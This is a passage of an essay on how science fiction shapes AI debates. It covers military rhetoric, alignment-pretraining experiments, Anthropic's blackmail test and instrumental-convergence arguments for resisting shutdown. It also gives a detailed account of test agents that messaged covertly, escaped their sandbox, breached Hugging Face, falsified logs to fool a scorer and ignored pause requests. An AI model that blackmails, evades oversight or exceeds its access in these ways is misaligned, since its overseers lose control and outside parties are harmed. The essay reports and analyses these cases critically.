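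### Generals, campaigners and the Terminator

Military officials mention *The Terminator* more often than *Mission: Impossible*. Reynolds (2023) collected examples from the American defence establishment in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 2016 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, talked about the "Terminator conundrum", asking what would happen when a lethal machine also had AI and how anyone would know what was in its mind. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, was more concerned about rivals. He asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that could decide faster, even if they decided badly.

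Selva mainly raised a moral doubt about such weapons, while Work's question could easily become a reason to build them. If the films had determined their views, they should have pushed both men in roughly the same direction. Lieutenant General John Shanahan told Congress that people had to believe military AI was "real and not just science fiction", so for him science fiction was an obstacle to that belief.

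Reynolds calls such references "rhetorical repertoires", a stock of familiar images that officials use to explain what is at stake. He thinks talk of Terminators may encourage an arms race, since no side would want to be without them. It may also distract people from the duller AI that armies already use to sort data, analyse intelligence and choose targets. Among other examples, he cites Palantir, an American data company, which claimed that its software was informing targeting decisions in Ukraine.

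These are plausible risks, but quotations show only how officials talk. None of Reynolds's examples shows that a film led to a purchase or a rule. The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, more than three years before Selva's remark, and that policy already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A famous label can also make a film look more influential than it was. Reynolds mentions the association between *Star Wars* and Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space, but Senator Edward Kennedy used the film's name to mock the plan the day after Reagan announced it.

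Opponents of autonomous weapons have used the imagery more deliberately. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London in April 2013 by parking a robot outside Parliament. Charli Carpenter, whose survey experiments tested whether the name "killer robots" affects the public, also interviewed leading advocates and attended their events for a 2016 article on science fiction and global policy. She mainly examined how fiction helps shape the ideas people use to discuss a weapon that hardly exists yet. This influence is subtler than a film persuading someone to join the campaign, and harder to prove, because nobody can observe how the same campaign would have gone without *The Terminator*.

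The founding members' earlier campaigns explain the demand for a treaty better than fiction does. Human Rights Watch and other founders had already campaigned against landmines and cluster bombs and won a treaty banning each, and they sought the same for these weapons. Fiction evidently influenced what the campaigners called the weapons and how they attracted journalists, but there is little sign that it determined their demands or the outcome. Governments began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014 and had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025.

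### What AI researchers and founders take from fiction

The people who build AI might be more open to the influence of these stories than generals are, since many of them grew up reading science fiction. Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed AI researchers for *What AI Researchers Read* about how stories had affected their careers, their research and their thinking about its consequences. Interviews can reveal influences that left no written record, such as a novel read at fourteen, but they depend on memory. They also leave out people who loved the same stories and chose other careers, so a researcher who recalls Asimov's robots as the start of their interest in AI may not show that such stories lead people into the field. The interviews are better evidence that researchers find fiction meaningful than that it shaped their choice of career.

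Founders have sometimes cited fiction as a warning. Elon Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, and he named *The Terminator* as an example of what could go wrong. Eighteen months later he helped found OpenAI, with the stated aim of developing AI that would benefit humanity. Musk also had other sources for his worry about AI. In August 2014 he publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, a nonfiction book in which Nick Bostrom argues at length that AI could pose the same danger.

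When Musk's later company xAI announced its chatbot Grok in November 2023, it said it had modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic novel about an electronic guidebook and the people who depend on it. A company's own description of its product is about as direct as evidence of fiction's influence gets. The novel explains Grok's joking tone, but not why xAI built a chatbot, a year after ChatGPT had shown how popular one could be.

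The best-known case is Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with an operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. In May 2024, on the day OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, its chief executive Sam Altman posted the word "her". Johansson then revealed that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice the product. She had refused, and she thought one of its voices sounded very like hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said that it belonged to another actress and was not meant to imitate Johansson. Altman's request and post are good evidence that the film affected how he wanted to present the product. Whether it affected the choice of that voice is still disputed, and talking assistants such as Siri predate the film.

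Critics accuse technology companies of building things that authors meant as warnings. In 2021 the writer Alex Blechman joked about a company that proudly announces it has created the "Torment Nexus" from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. Two years later the novelist Charles Stross argued seriously that billionaires were trying to make the science fiction of their youth real, although its authors had written it to entertain and had filled it with their own political assumptions. Palantir, for example, is named after the seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings*, through which the enemy misleads people who look into them. Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta after the metaverse, a virtual world in Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992). In that novel, private companies have taken over most of what used to be the United States.

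One reply is that a reader can want a machine from an unpleasant society without wanting the society. Enjoying video calls doesn't mean someone has misunderstood Orwell, even though his telescreen could do something similar. *Her* also isn't clearly a warning, since its AI is kind and eventually leaves. The critics, like the founders, may also exaggerate fiction's influence. Facebook bought a maker of virtual-reality headsets seven years before it renamed itself Meta, so *Snow Crash* may have contributed little more than the name.

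This reply is weakest where the danger comes from the machine's ordinary use. If a company sells a mass surveillance system, the buyer gains power over the people being watched, whatever the company's founders once read. But the objection is then to the product, and it would be just as strong if the company had a different name.

### Stories in the text that trains AI

The systems that founders build learn from nearly all of these stories, not just the ones the founders take seriously. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection taken mostly from the internet. This stage is called pretraining, and the collection includes science fiction and discussions of it, as well as news about AI and research on how AI might go wrong. Developers then train the model further to make it a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training.

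Some researchers suspect that if most text about AI describes machines that deceive people and resist being switched off, a model that has to act as an AI may predict this behaviour and therefore produce it. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training small language models from scratch on 500 billion tokens (pieces of text, often a short word) and then on another 50 billion of better quality. The models had the same design and differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data.

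The researchers trained one version of the model on ordinary web text. For a second, they used a list of keywords to find and replace text that discussed AI or mentioned hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the total. They trained two more versions on the ordinary text plus documents that other AI systems had written for the experiment, which made up about 1% of the total. One set of documents shows an AI doing the wrong thing in a high-stakes situation, while the other shows it doing the right thing and explains why.

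The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' official specification or, secretly, to the current AI's values. About a third of the scenarios came from textbooks, and none of the added documents covered them. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before post-training.

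| What the model read about AI | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI clearly affects its answers. The good examples made by far the largest difference, and they worked equally well on questions the documents had not covered. The bad examples had less effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, roughly what choosing at random would produce, and did not raise it on the textbook questions. The effect was much larger when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only in a final stage, about 1% of training. The model then chose the misaligned action in 73.5% of the article questions and 68% of the textbook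 ones.

After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The model trained throughout on text about misbehaving AI did so 21% of the time, less often than the ordinary model. When the bad examples came only at the end of training, the figure was 43%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later, but they have no firm explanation. Their results therefore do not support the simple rule that more stories about evil AI produce worse AI.

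The experiment also did not isolate the effect of fiction. The keyword list removed news and research about AI as well as HAL, and the added documents ranged from research papers to film plots. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used fiction alone, but only with good examples. They inserted friendly AI companions into old novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, and wrote nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous artificial character. Both sets did far worse than the documents about high-stakes decisions, possibly because most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other people, or because the more successful documents closely resembled the test. The researchers did not run a matching experiment with stories about hostile machines.

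The experiment has other limits. The models are far smaller than commercial ones, the researchers had the resources to train each version only once, and choosing between two written options is much easier than carrying out an action. Having only one training run matters least for the good examples, because a fall from 45% to 9% is unlikely to be due to chance.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has connected fiction with a more dramatic kind of misbehaviour, blackmail. In May 2025 it disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had often blackmailed someone in a test, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*. In a version that Anthropic later described, the model handles email at an invented company. The messages show that a man called Kyle is about to shut the model down and that he is having an affair, which the model can threaten to expose.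 Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

The test scenario would suit a sequel to *2001*, and Anthropic's researchers knew that it made a good story. One of them told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The test therefore provides little evidence of how often a model would meet such a situation at work.

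In the longer *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed the behaviour to a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered a model acting by itself with tools such as email. They think that, without suitable training, the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do, an expectation it "most likely" learned from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it was playing a character.

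The researchers then had a model write new stories about AI that behaves well. Many described difficult conversations with users, and none were about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to other training documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on a larger set that combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

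These results are good evidence that stories can improve a model, at least when written for that purpose. They partly conflict with the poor results that Tice and colleagues got from fiction, perhaps because Anthropic used larger models and its stories described the character's reasons in detail. The claim that bad stories caused the blackmail in the first place is much less secure, because Anthropic added good stories but did not train a model without the bad ones. It also got excellent results from a small set of conversations in which Claude advises a person with an ethical dilemma, though a shortage of good advice on the internet is an unlikely cause of the blackmail. Good stories could likewise have helped even if bad stories were not the cause.

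The headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* left out the words "most likely" and the gap in the company's own training. That gap is the better-supported part of the explanation, and Anthropic could do something about it. Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have not blackmailed anyone in this test. For Haiku 4.5, that is partly because the company trained it on very similar situations. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide a problem without solving it, and that their tests cannot yet rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

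All of these experiments are about takeover stories. The correct answer to the question about the successor is to follow the developers' specification, which is reassuring only if the developers can be trusted. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Player Piano* are also widely discussed online, but neither team tested whether a model trained on text about them is less likely to help its owners control other people.

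## What does the takeover picture get right, and what does it leave out?

Takeover stories are roughly right about why a capable machine might act against people, but wrong about much of what audiences remember. Researchers who worry about takeover argue that a system with almost any goal would do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. They don't expect a computer to wake up and start hating humanity. People who worry about takeover disagree about whether to compare it with *The Terminator*. Their debate now includes a real case from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers.

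### Why a chess robot would resist being switched off

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot with the seemingly harmless goal of playing chess. Unless its designers take special precautions, he wrote, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) simplified the argument about being turned off so that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends. A robot that is off can't play chess, so a robot that aims to play good chess should try to stay on.

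The robot in this example compares possible futures only by how much good chess they contain. Futures in which someone has unplugged it contain none, so it has a reason to avoid being unplugged, even though it has no wish to live and bears nobody ill will. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would improve its play, and money to buy more of it.

Nick Bostrom made the argument more general by separating final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a very intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as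 its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, which means many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Self-preservation is one of these. Another is keeping one's final goals unchanged, because a machine that lets people rewrite its goal is less likely to achieve its current one. If Bostrom is right, correcting a superintelligent machine's goals could be as hard as switching it off. He avoids Omohundro's term "drives" because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. He points out that most people have a good reason to fill in their tax returns but no drive to do it.

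Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point with a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he blames the practice of giving machines a fixed goal, and proposes machines that are unsure what people want and have to learn it from them. An example shows why this might help. Suppose a robot has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to its owner. Going ahead regardless is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets its owner decide, and she knows which case she is in, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, which is worth 5 on average. The robot therefore does better by letting her switch it off. This advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain that it knows what she wants, and shrinks if she often judges badly.

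Omohundro's robot and Bostrom's sand-counter show that a machine could have a reason to resist people, but not that it will resist or that it will succeed. Bostrom's case for self-preservation assumes a final goal that reaches some way into the future, so a program that answers one question and stops would have little reason to seek power. The philosopher Gallow tested the convergence thesis with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. He asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires and keep its options open, but not to pursue everything on Bostrom's list, and concluded that this only weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe. Real systems' goals aren't picked at random, however. Companies train AI agents to finish long tasks, so the convergence argument may apply to them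 better than to Gallow's average agent, or worse if the training also teaches them when to stop.

### Skynet against the argument

In the first two Terminator films, Skynet acts to remove a threat and to stay switched on, which fits the argument from instrumental goals fairly well. Critics often say that Skynet hates people, but nothing in these films supports this. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that the critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which an agent of the machines compares humanity to a plague. However, Cameron's films leave out half of the argument, because they never show what Skynet wants to survive for. Omohundro's robot protects itself so that it can play chess. Without a further goal, Skynet's drive to survive looks like an animal instinct, and a viewer could reasonably conclude that a machine without such an instinct would be safe.

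Consciousness matters much more in the films than in the argument. In *Terminator 2* the trouble starts when Skynet becomes self-aware, but a chess program could compare possible futures without experiencing anything. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, points out that if a driverless car runs you over, it makes no difference to you whether the car feels conscious. A machine does need some information about itself, because it can't plan around an off switch without some record that the switch exists and that pressing it would end its work. A language model can get this information from its training text or from the emails it is given, as Claude did in Anthropic's blackmail test, without any moment of awakening.

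Skynet has no body, although its most famous weapon, the Terminator, does. Saffari and colleagues (2021) surveyed 108 robots in science fiction films and found that 74 (69%) were humanoid. This is practical for films, because an actor can play a humanoid robot and an audience can read its face. But the takeover argument applies equally to software on rented servers. Someone watching for robot soldiers would overlook what a system with internet access can do: send messages, move money, use stolen passwords, and pay or trick people into doing physical work.

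Researchers disagree about how fast an AI takeover would be, and the films show a fast one. Skynet attacks only 25 days after its operators switch it on. skluug calls this a fairly faithful picture of the fast takeover described by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which a single system soon becomes able to endanger everybody. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has described two slower failures. In the first, AI systems get very good at raising whatever people can measure, such as the number of crimes reported as solved, while people lose control of what they actually care about. This is closer to Samuel Butler's gradual domestication than to Cameron's war, and nobody could give a date for it. In the second, systems that have learned to seek influence gain so much of it that people can't recover when something breaks.

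In Vox, the journalist Dylan Matthews used Christiano's essay to argue that an AI disaster won't look like *The Terminator*, and took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant the word more broadly, with control of the military as a central example. The second scenario is therefore closer to the film than Matthews's headline suggests.

The films mislead most about the chance of fighting back. Survivors of the nuclear war fight Skynet with guns for decades and eventually win. skluug points out that the machines never do anything especially clever, and that there would be no film if people had no chance. A system far more capable than humans would presumably not start a war it might lose. It would do better to behave well until nobody could stop it. If so, people have to act before such a system exists, or while it is still weak enough to control. Sarah Connor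 reaches the same conclusion in *Terminator 2* when she goes after the laboratory, but the sequels kept returning to the war.

### Should anyone say "like *The Terminator*"?

Many people who take the risk seriously dislike the comparison with science fiction. In its guide to the benefits and risks of AI, the Future of Life Institute complains about news articles that show an evil-looking robot with a weapon. It considers them useful only as a neat summary of what researchers don't worry about, because they combine misconceptions about consciousness, evil and robots. In a 2018 interview quoted by skluug, the writer Sam Harris called the Hollywood scenario "a cartoon fear", and Yudkowsky said that everyone on all sides was annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that science fiction about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity"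 had damaged work on AI risk, because people who picture such robots will find the whole idea ridiculous.

Yudkowsky had given a more careful reason in a 2007 essay on what he called the logical fallacy of generalisation from fictional evidence. He argued that people who would never cite *The Terminator* as proof still reason as if it had happened. When asked about advanced AI, they start from the film and discuss how reality might differ from it. But the film isn't evidence about real AI, because its makers could have chosen the same ending whether real AI was dangerous or harmless. A storyteller also has to settle every detail, including the many that a forecaster should leave open and assign probabilities to. Someone who starts from the film and corrects it one detail at a time will usually stop too soon, so their prediction will still mostly match the film.

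People make the mistake Yudkowsky describes with comforting fiction too, when they expect robots to be safe because Asimov's robots obey the Three Laws, or expect humans to win because John Connor's resistance wins.

skluug answers the public complaints by insisting that the resemblance is real. The case for concern has two steps: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. These are also the reasons why rogue AI makes a believable plot. When someone asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator*, they are evidently not asking about time travel. They want to know whether machines might kill everyone. An expert who says no, and then describes machines that might kill everyone, leaves the listener wondering whether they have misunderstood or the expert is hiding something. skluug suspects that many experts reject the comparison mainly because they are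 afraid of sounding crazy, and calls this dishonest, though not deliberately so.

skluug and Yudkowsky are right about different things. Yudkowsky objects to using a film as a reason to believe something, while skluug wants to use it to explain a belief that people hold on other grounds, and one can do the second without the first. But skluug goes a little too far in saying that people write such stories because AI might really turn on humanity. Studios also make them because a war with machines sells tickets, so their number tells us hardly anything about the danger. The comparison also works badly on the points where the film is misleading. An expert who says "yes, like Skynet" still has to add that the machine needs no body and no awakening, and that there might be no resistance.

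The two camps also disagree about how the comparison affects audiences, and neither has much evidence. skluug mentions asteroids as an encouraging example. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how American efforts to detect them won support after a comet hit Jupiter and the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out. But the comet was real and in the news, and Ord isn't optimistic about repeating this success with other risks. Piper's fear of ridicule is just as hard to confirm. In Young and Carpenter's experiment, the name "killer robots" made no significant difference to the public as a whole. Nobody can infer from a study of weapons that the same is true of AI takeover, but if it is, the choice of comparison may matter less to the public than both camps assume.

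### The claim that the fear comes from the films

Some sceptics think both camps are repeating a story they saw as teenagers. The blogger djhdcj, in *Skynet on the Brain*, argues that the alarm about AI takes its images, urgency and shape from fiction. Even people who would never mention James Cameron warn of a single threshold that changes everything, an opponent with almost unlimited powers and a short time left to act, which is the plot of *Terminator 2*. djhdcj connects this with the availability heuristic, the finding that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example, such as a metal skeleton walking out of a fire. In this view, chatbots only had to become good enough to trigger a fear people already had.

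djhdcj also raises the answer to this argument. Where a fear comes from doesn't determine whether it is justified. People told stories about the sky falling long before anyone knew about asteroids, and asteroids are real. Omohundro's chess robot would have the same reason to stay on if nobody had ever made a film about Skynet, so a critic has to find a mistake in the reasoning, as Gallow tries to do. Describing the fear as a cultural reflex is also convenient for anyone who would prefer no regulation at all.

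The claim about origins is more useful when it identifies a specific part of the worry that nobody has argued for. A good example is the idea that danger begins when a machine becomes conscious, which the films repeat constantly but the argument doesn't need. The idea of a sudden threshold is a less clear case. It resembles Judgment Day, but researchers have separate reasons for it, such as the possibility that AI could speed up its own development. Christiano is also worried even though he expects no such threshold.

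djhdcj's other complaint, which takes up Asimov's, is about remedies. If people see AI as a monster and not as a product, djhdcj argues, they overlook the ordinary rules for dangerous products, such as testing standards and liability, and they may also neglect the harm that present systems do. These rules would have been relevant in July 2026, when software that a company was testing did damage somewhere else.

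### Skynet Day

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. An Associated Press article published by WTOP reported that people were calling 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement, "Skynet Day". The article added that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

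OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents shared a service that supplied software packages, and they found they could leave one another messages there in the names of folders they created. They also used flaws in the service to reach the internet, where they found working Hugging Face passwords and keys that someone had left exposed. Between 10 and 13 July, they used these and several previously unknown security flaws to get deep into Hugging Face's systems.

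METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the message board. But of the 533 agents METR counted as active there when the attack spread, more than 90% soon joined the attack.

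### What the name captured

The comparison with Skynet was right about the most important fact, that AI agents did something serious nobody had told them to do. It was also right that the agents worked together. Some looked for passwords, others tested ways in and others coordinated. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others.

METR found that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined it anyway because they thought it would help the group's research. This counts against an earlier, more reassuring account in Fortune (2026), which suggested in late July that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating, since they were only looking for answers to a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes from the agents' written reasoning.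 One agent noted that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as permission.

Parts of the incident closely match Omohundro's 2008 prediction. Software with a narrow task broke into other machines and gathered resources with little regard for the owners. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own task and collected access, information and passwords because these might be useful to the group. After Hugging Face cut them off, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Some also learned to falsify the record of their actions by showing a harmless command in place of the one they had run. METR found this in about 7% of the records it examined, always as small tests. In the cases it saw, the falsified records were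 meant to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

Self-preservation, the part of the argument that Skynet illustrates best, fits much less well. OpenAI's summary describes no attempt by the agents to stop anyone from switching them off. Some even volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own run but might teach the others something. Bostrom had suggested that software which can copy itself exactly might care little about any one copy and a great deal about its goal. This explains only part of what happened, because the agents had different tasks, and an agent that aimed solely at passing its own test would not give it up to help the others. The volunteers that other agents recruited often had less to lose, because they had little of their budget left or already expected to fail. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help "peers". OpenAI traces the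 unauthorised messaging to training in which agents worked as a team, and that training may explain the helpfulness too. If so, the agents were following a habit from training as much as any calculation about how to reach their goals.

Unlike Skynet, which acts as one mind, they got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. A few refused to take part, and one wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical". OpenAI adds that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

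### What the name hid

OpenAI had deliberately left out several safeguards, though someone who had heard only the words "Skynet Day" would probably imagine a machine that had escaped them. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity or the instructions and checks used in its public products. An internal research model that it had never intended to release carried out most of the attack. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the normal ChatGPT set-up could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test by a factor of more than 100. It also concluded that its existing system for monitoring what models write as they reason would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been on for these tests.

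These figures come from the company whose conduct is in question, and it ran the experiments afterwards, when it knew what to look for. They still suggest that people's decisions about a model can make it far more or far less dangerous, whereas in the films nothing the operators do on the last night makes any difference.

The name also suggests the wrong motive, since the agents were trying to get a good score. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the benchmark's programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness, so many agents had an impossible task and no good way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the benchmark's published description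 and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer.

OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have just handed in their flags, and the attack did not raise their scores. They acted more like a large group of students breaking into an office to see the marking scheme than like a military computer fighting for its life. That isn't much more comforting, because Hugging Face was just as badly breached whatever the reason, and thousands of training tasks reward a system for getting a high score, whereas a wish to destroy humanity would be rare and easy to notice.

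Questions about responsibility are the hardest to see through the film, because the usual sense of "Skynet" includes a guilty machine but no company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs or failed to act on them. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and getting internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.
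- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in this same test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI took it offline the next day, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted cyber testing on 7 July, a day before the agents set up the new message board.

According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response in early July didn't know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is accurate about the attack itself, but people chose to run the test with fewer safeguards, continue it after the alarm and restart it after the crash. They seem to have been careless and rushed, much like the contractor and the generals in Cameron's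 films.

The legal consequences were unclear at first. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The article said the case would probably raise questions about liability and about when companies must disclose such incidents. Intent is a poor guide to either question, since a company can do serious damage by accident.

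Another group of sceptics suspected that the frightening version of events served OpenAI's interests. HotNews.ro's Romanian article *A venit „Ziua Skynet” și noi n-am băgat de seamă* ("Skynet Day came and we didn't notice") reports that computer scientists doubted such an attack could have gone unnoticed inside the company. It cites John Thickstun of Cornell University, who wrote in The Guardian that OpenAI habitually and loudly announced that its AI was dangerous so that investors would hear how powerful it was. His early example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI in 2019 called too dangerous to release.

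This suspicion is reasonable as a comment on publicity, but the evidence for the break-in doesn't depend on OpenAI's word. Hugging Face discovered and reported it without knowing who was responsible, and METR later examined the agents' messages. METR describes the limits of its own account at length. OpenAI supplied the data, chose the dates and could remove confidential details. There was also so much text that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which often made mistakes. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

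## What does the control picture get right, and what does it leave out?

The name "Skynet Day" obscured the fact that a company was behind the Hugging Face attack. Someone who had learned about AI from *Rollerball* or *The Circle* would have asked about the company first. Control stories draw attention to who owns a machine and who could have stopped it. They also show that an AI that does exactly what its owner wants can still be a disaster for everyone else. But the machines in these stories usually obey, and somebody usually wanted the harm they do, whereas real AI can disobey or cause harm that nobody wanted.

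### Corporations as "slow AI"

The science fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross both claimed in December 2017 that the fear of runaway AI is largely a disguised fear of corporations. They started from a thought experiment in which an AI with a harmless goal, such as making paperclips, becomes so good at it that it turns everything within reach into paperclips. Elon Musk had told a similar story about an AI that covers the Earth in strawberry fields.

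Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, argued in five steps:

1. The strawberry AI pursues one goal without limit and never asks whether this is a good idea.
2. Nothing about superintelligence requires it to be like that. It could just as well be a genie that solves the world's problems, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems nobody else can follow.
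3. Technology companies do behave like that. They try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors, and the market discourages their managers from stopping to think.
4. Technologists who imagine a superintelligence are therefore describing their own companies without realising it.
5. People should worry about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon instead.

Chiang's examples include Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. He considered whether technology companies were talking about killer AI to distract the public, but rejected this. Mark Zuckerberg would then have been giving the loudest warnings, and he was fairly relaxed about AI. Chiang thought the fears were sincere but mistaken.

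In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. A company is a legal person with goals of its own, and it can replace its employees as a body replaces cells. Whatever it makes, it must also earn revenue or a bigger company will take it over. He thought Musk should have recognised the paperclip machine in his own businesses, since Tesla maximises batteries and SpaceX maximises cargo in orbit. The blog Boing Boing (2017) took up the idea the same year.

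Cars are the best example in Stross's talk. Car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers have together shaped laws and cities to suit cars, and about 1.25 million people die in road accidents every year. None of these companies wants anybody to die. Governments made cars safer by imposing rules, and Stross sees regulators as society's main defence against its slow AIs. But a regulator may end up working for the industry it is supposed to control, often because few other people understand the technology. It may also make rules too late. The European Union's requirement for websites to warn people about cookies took effect in 2011, by which time Stross thinks it was about fifteen years out of date.

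### Does the conclusion follow?

Chiang and Stross describe real faults in companies, but drawing a conclusion about AI from those faults is much harder. Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, pointed out that a resemblance between two things doesn't show that one of them is imaginary. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but this doesn't show that fusion power is impossible. Alexander, a psychiatrist, was also wary of claims that people are projecting their own faults onto something else. A woman who says her husband hates their children may be right, even if it sounds clever to say that she is really talking about herself.

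Alexander added that the worry didn't come from Silicon Valley. Bostrom was at Oxford, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking took up the idea before the technology billionaires did. Alexander overstates this a little, since Yudkowsky's institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005. But the worry didn't begin as a projection of start-up habits, since Samuel Butler raised it in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863.

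The argument depends mostly on Chiang's second step, that a superintelligence could take almost any form "with equal justification". Omohundro's chess robot casts doubt on this because its goal is harmless too. Chiang's mathematician might act as the robot does. One of Alexander's readers commented that if he cared only about proving theorems, he would want to use other people's atoms to extend his own brain. Chiang doesn't discuss this reasoning. In 2023 he told Perrigo, a journalist at Time, that a computer that makes itself smarter was "a really interesting story idea" and that it was jarring to hear people talk as if it would happen. Neither remark is a reason to think the idea false.

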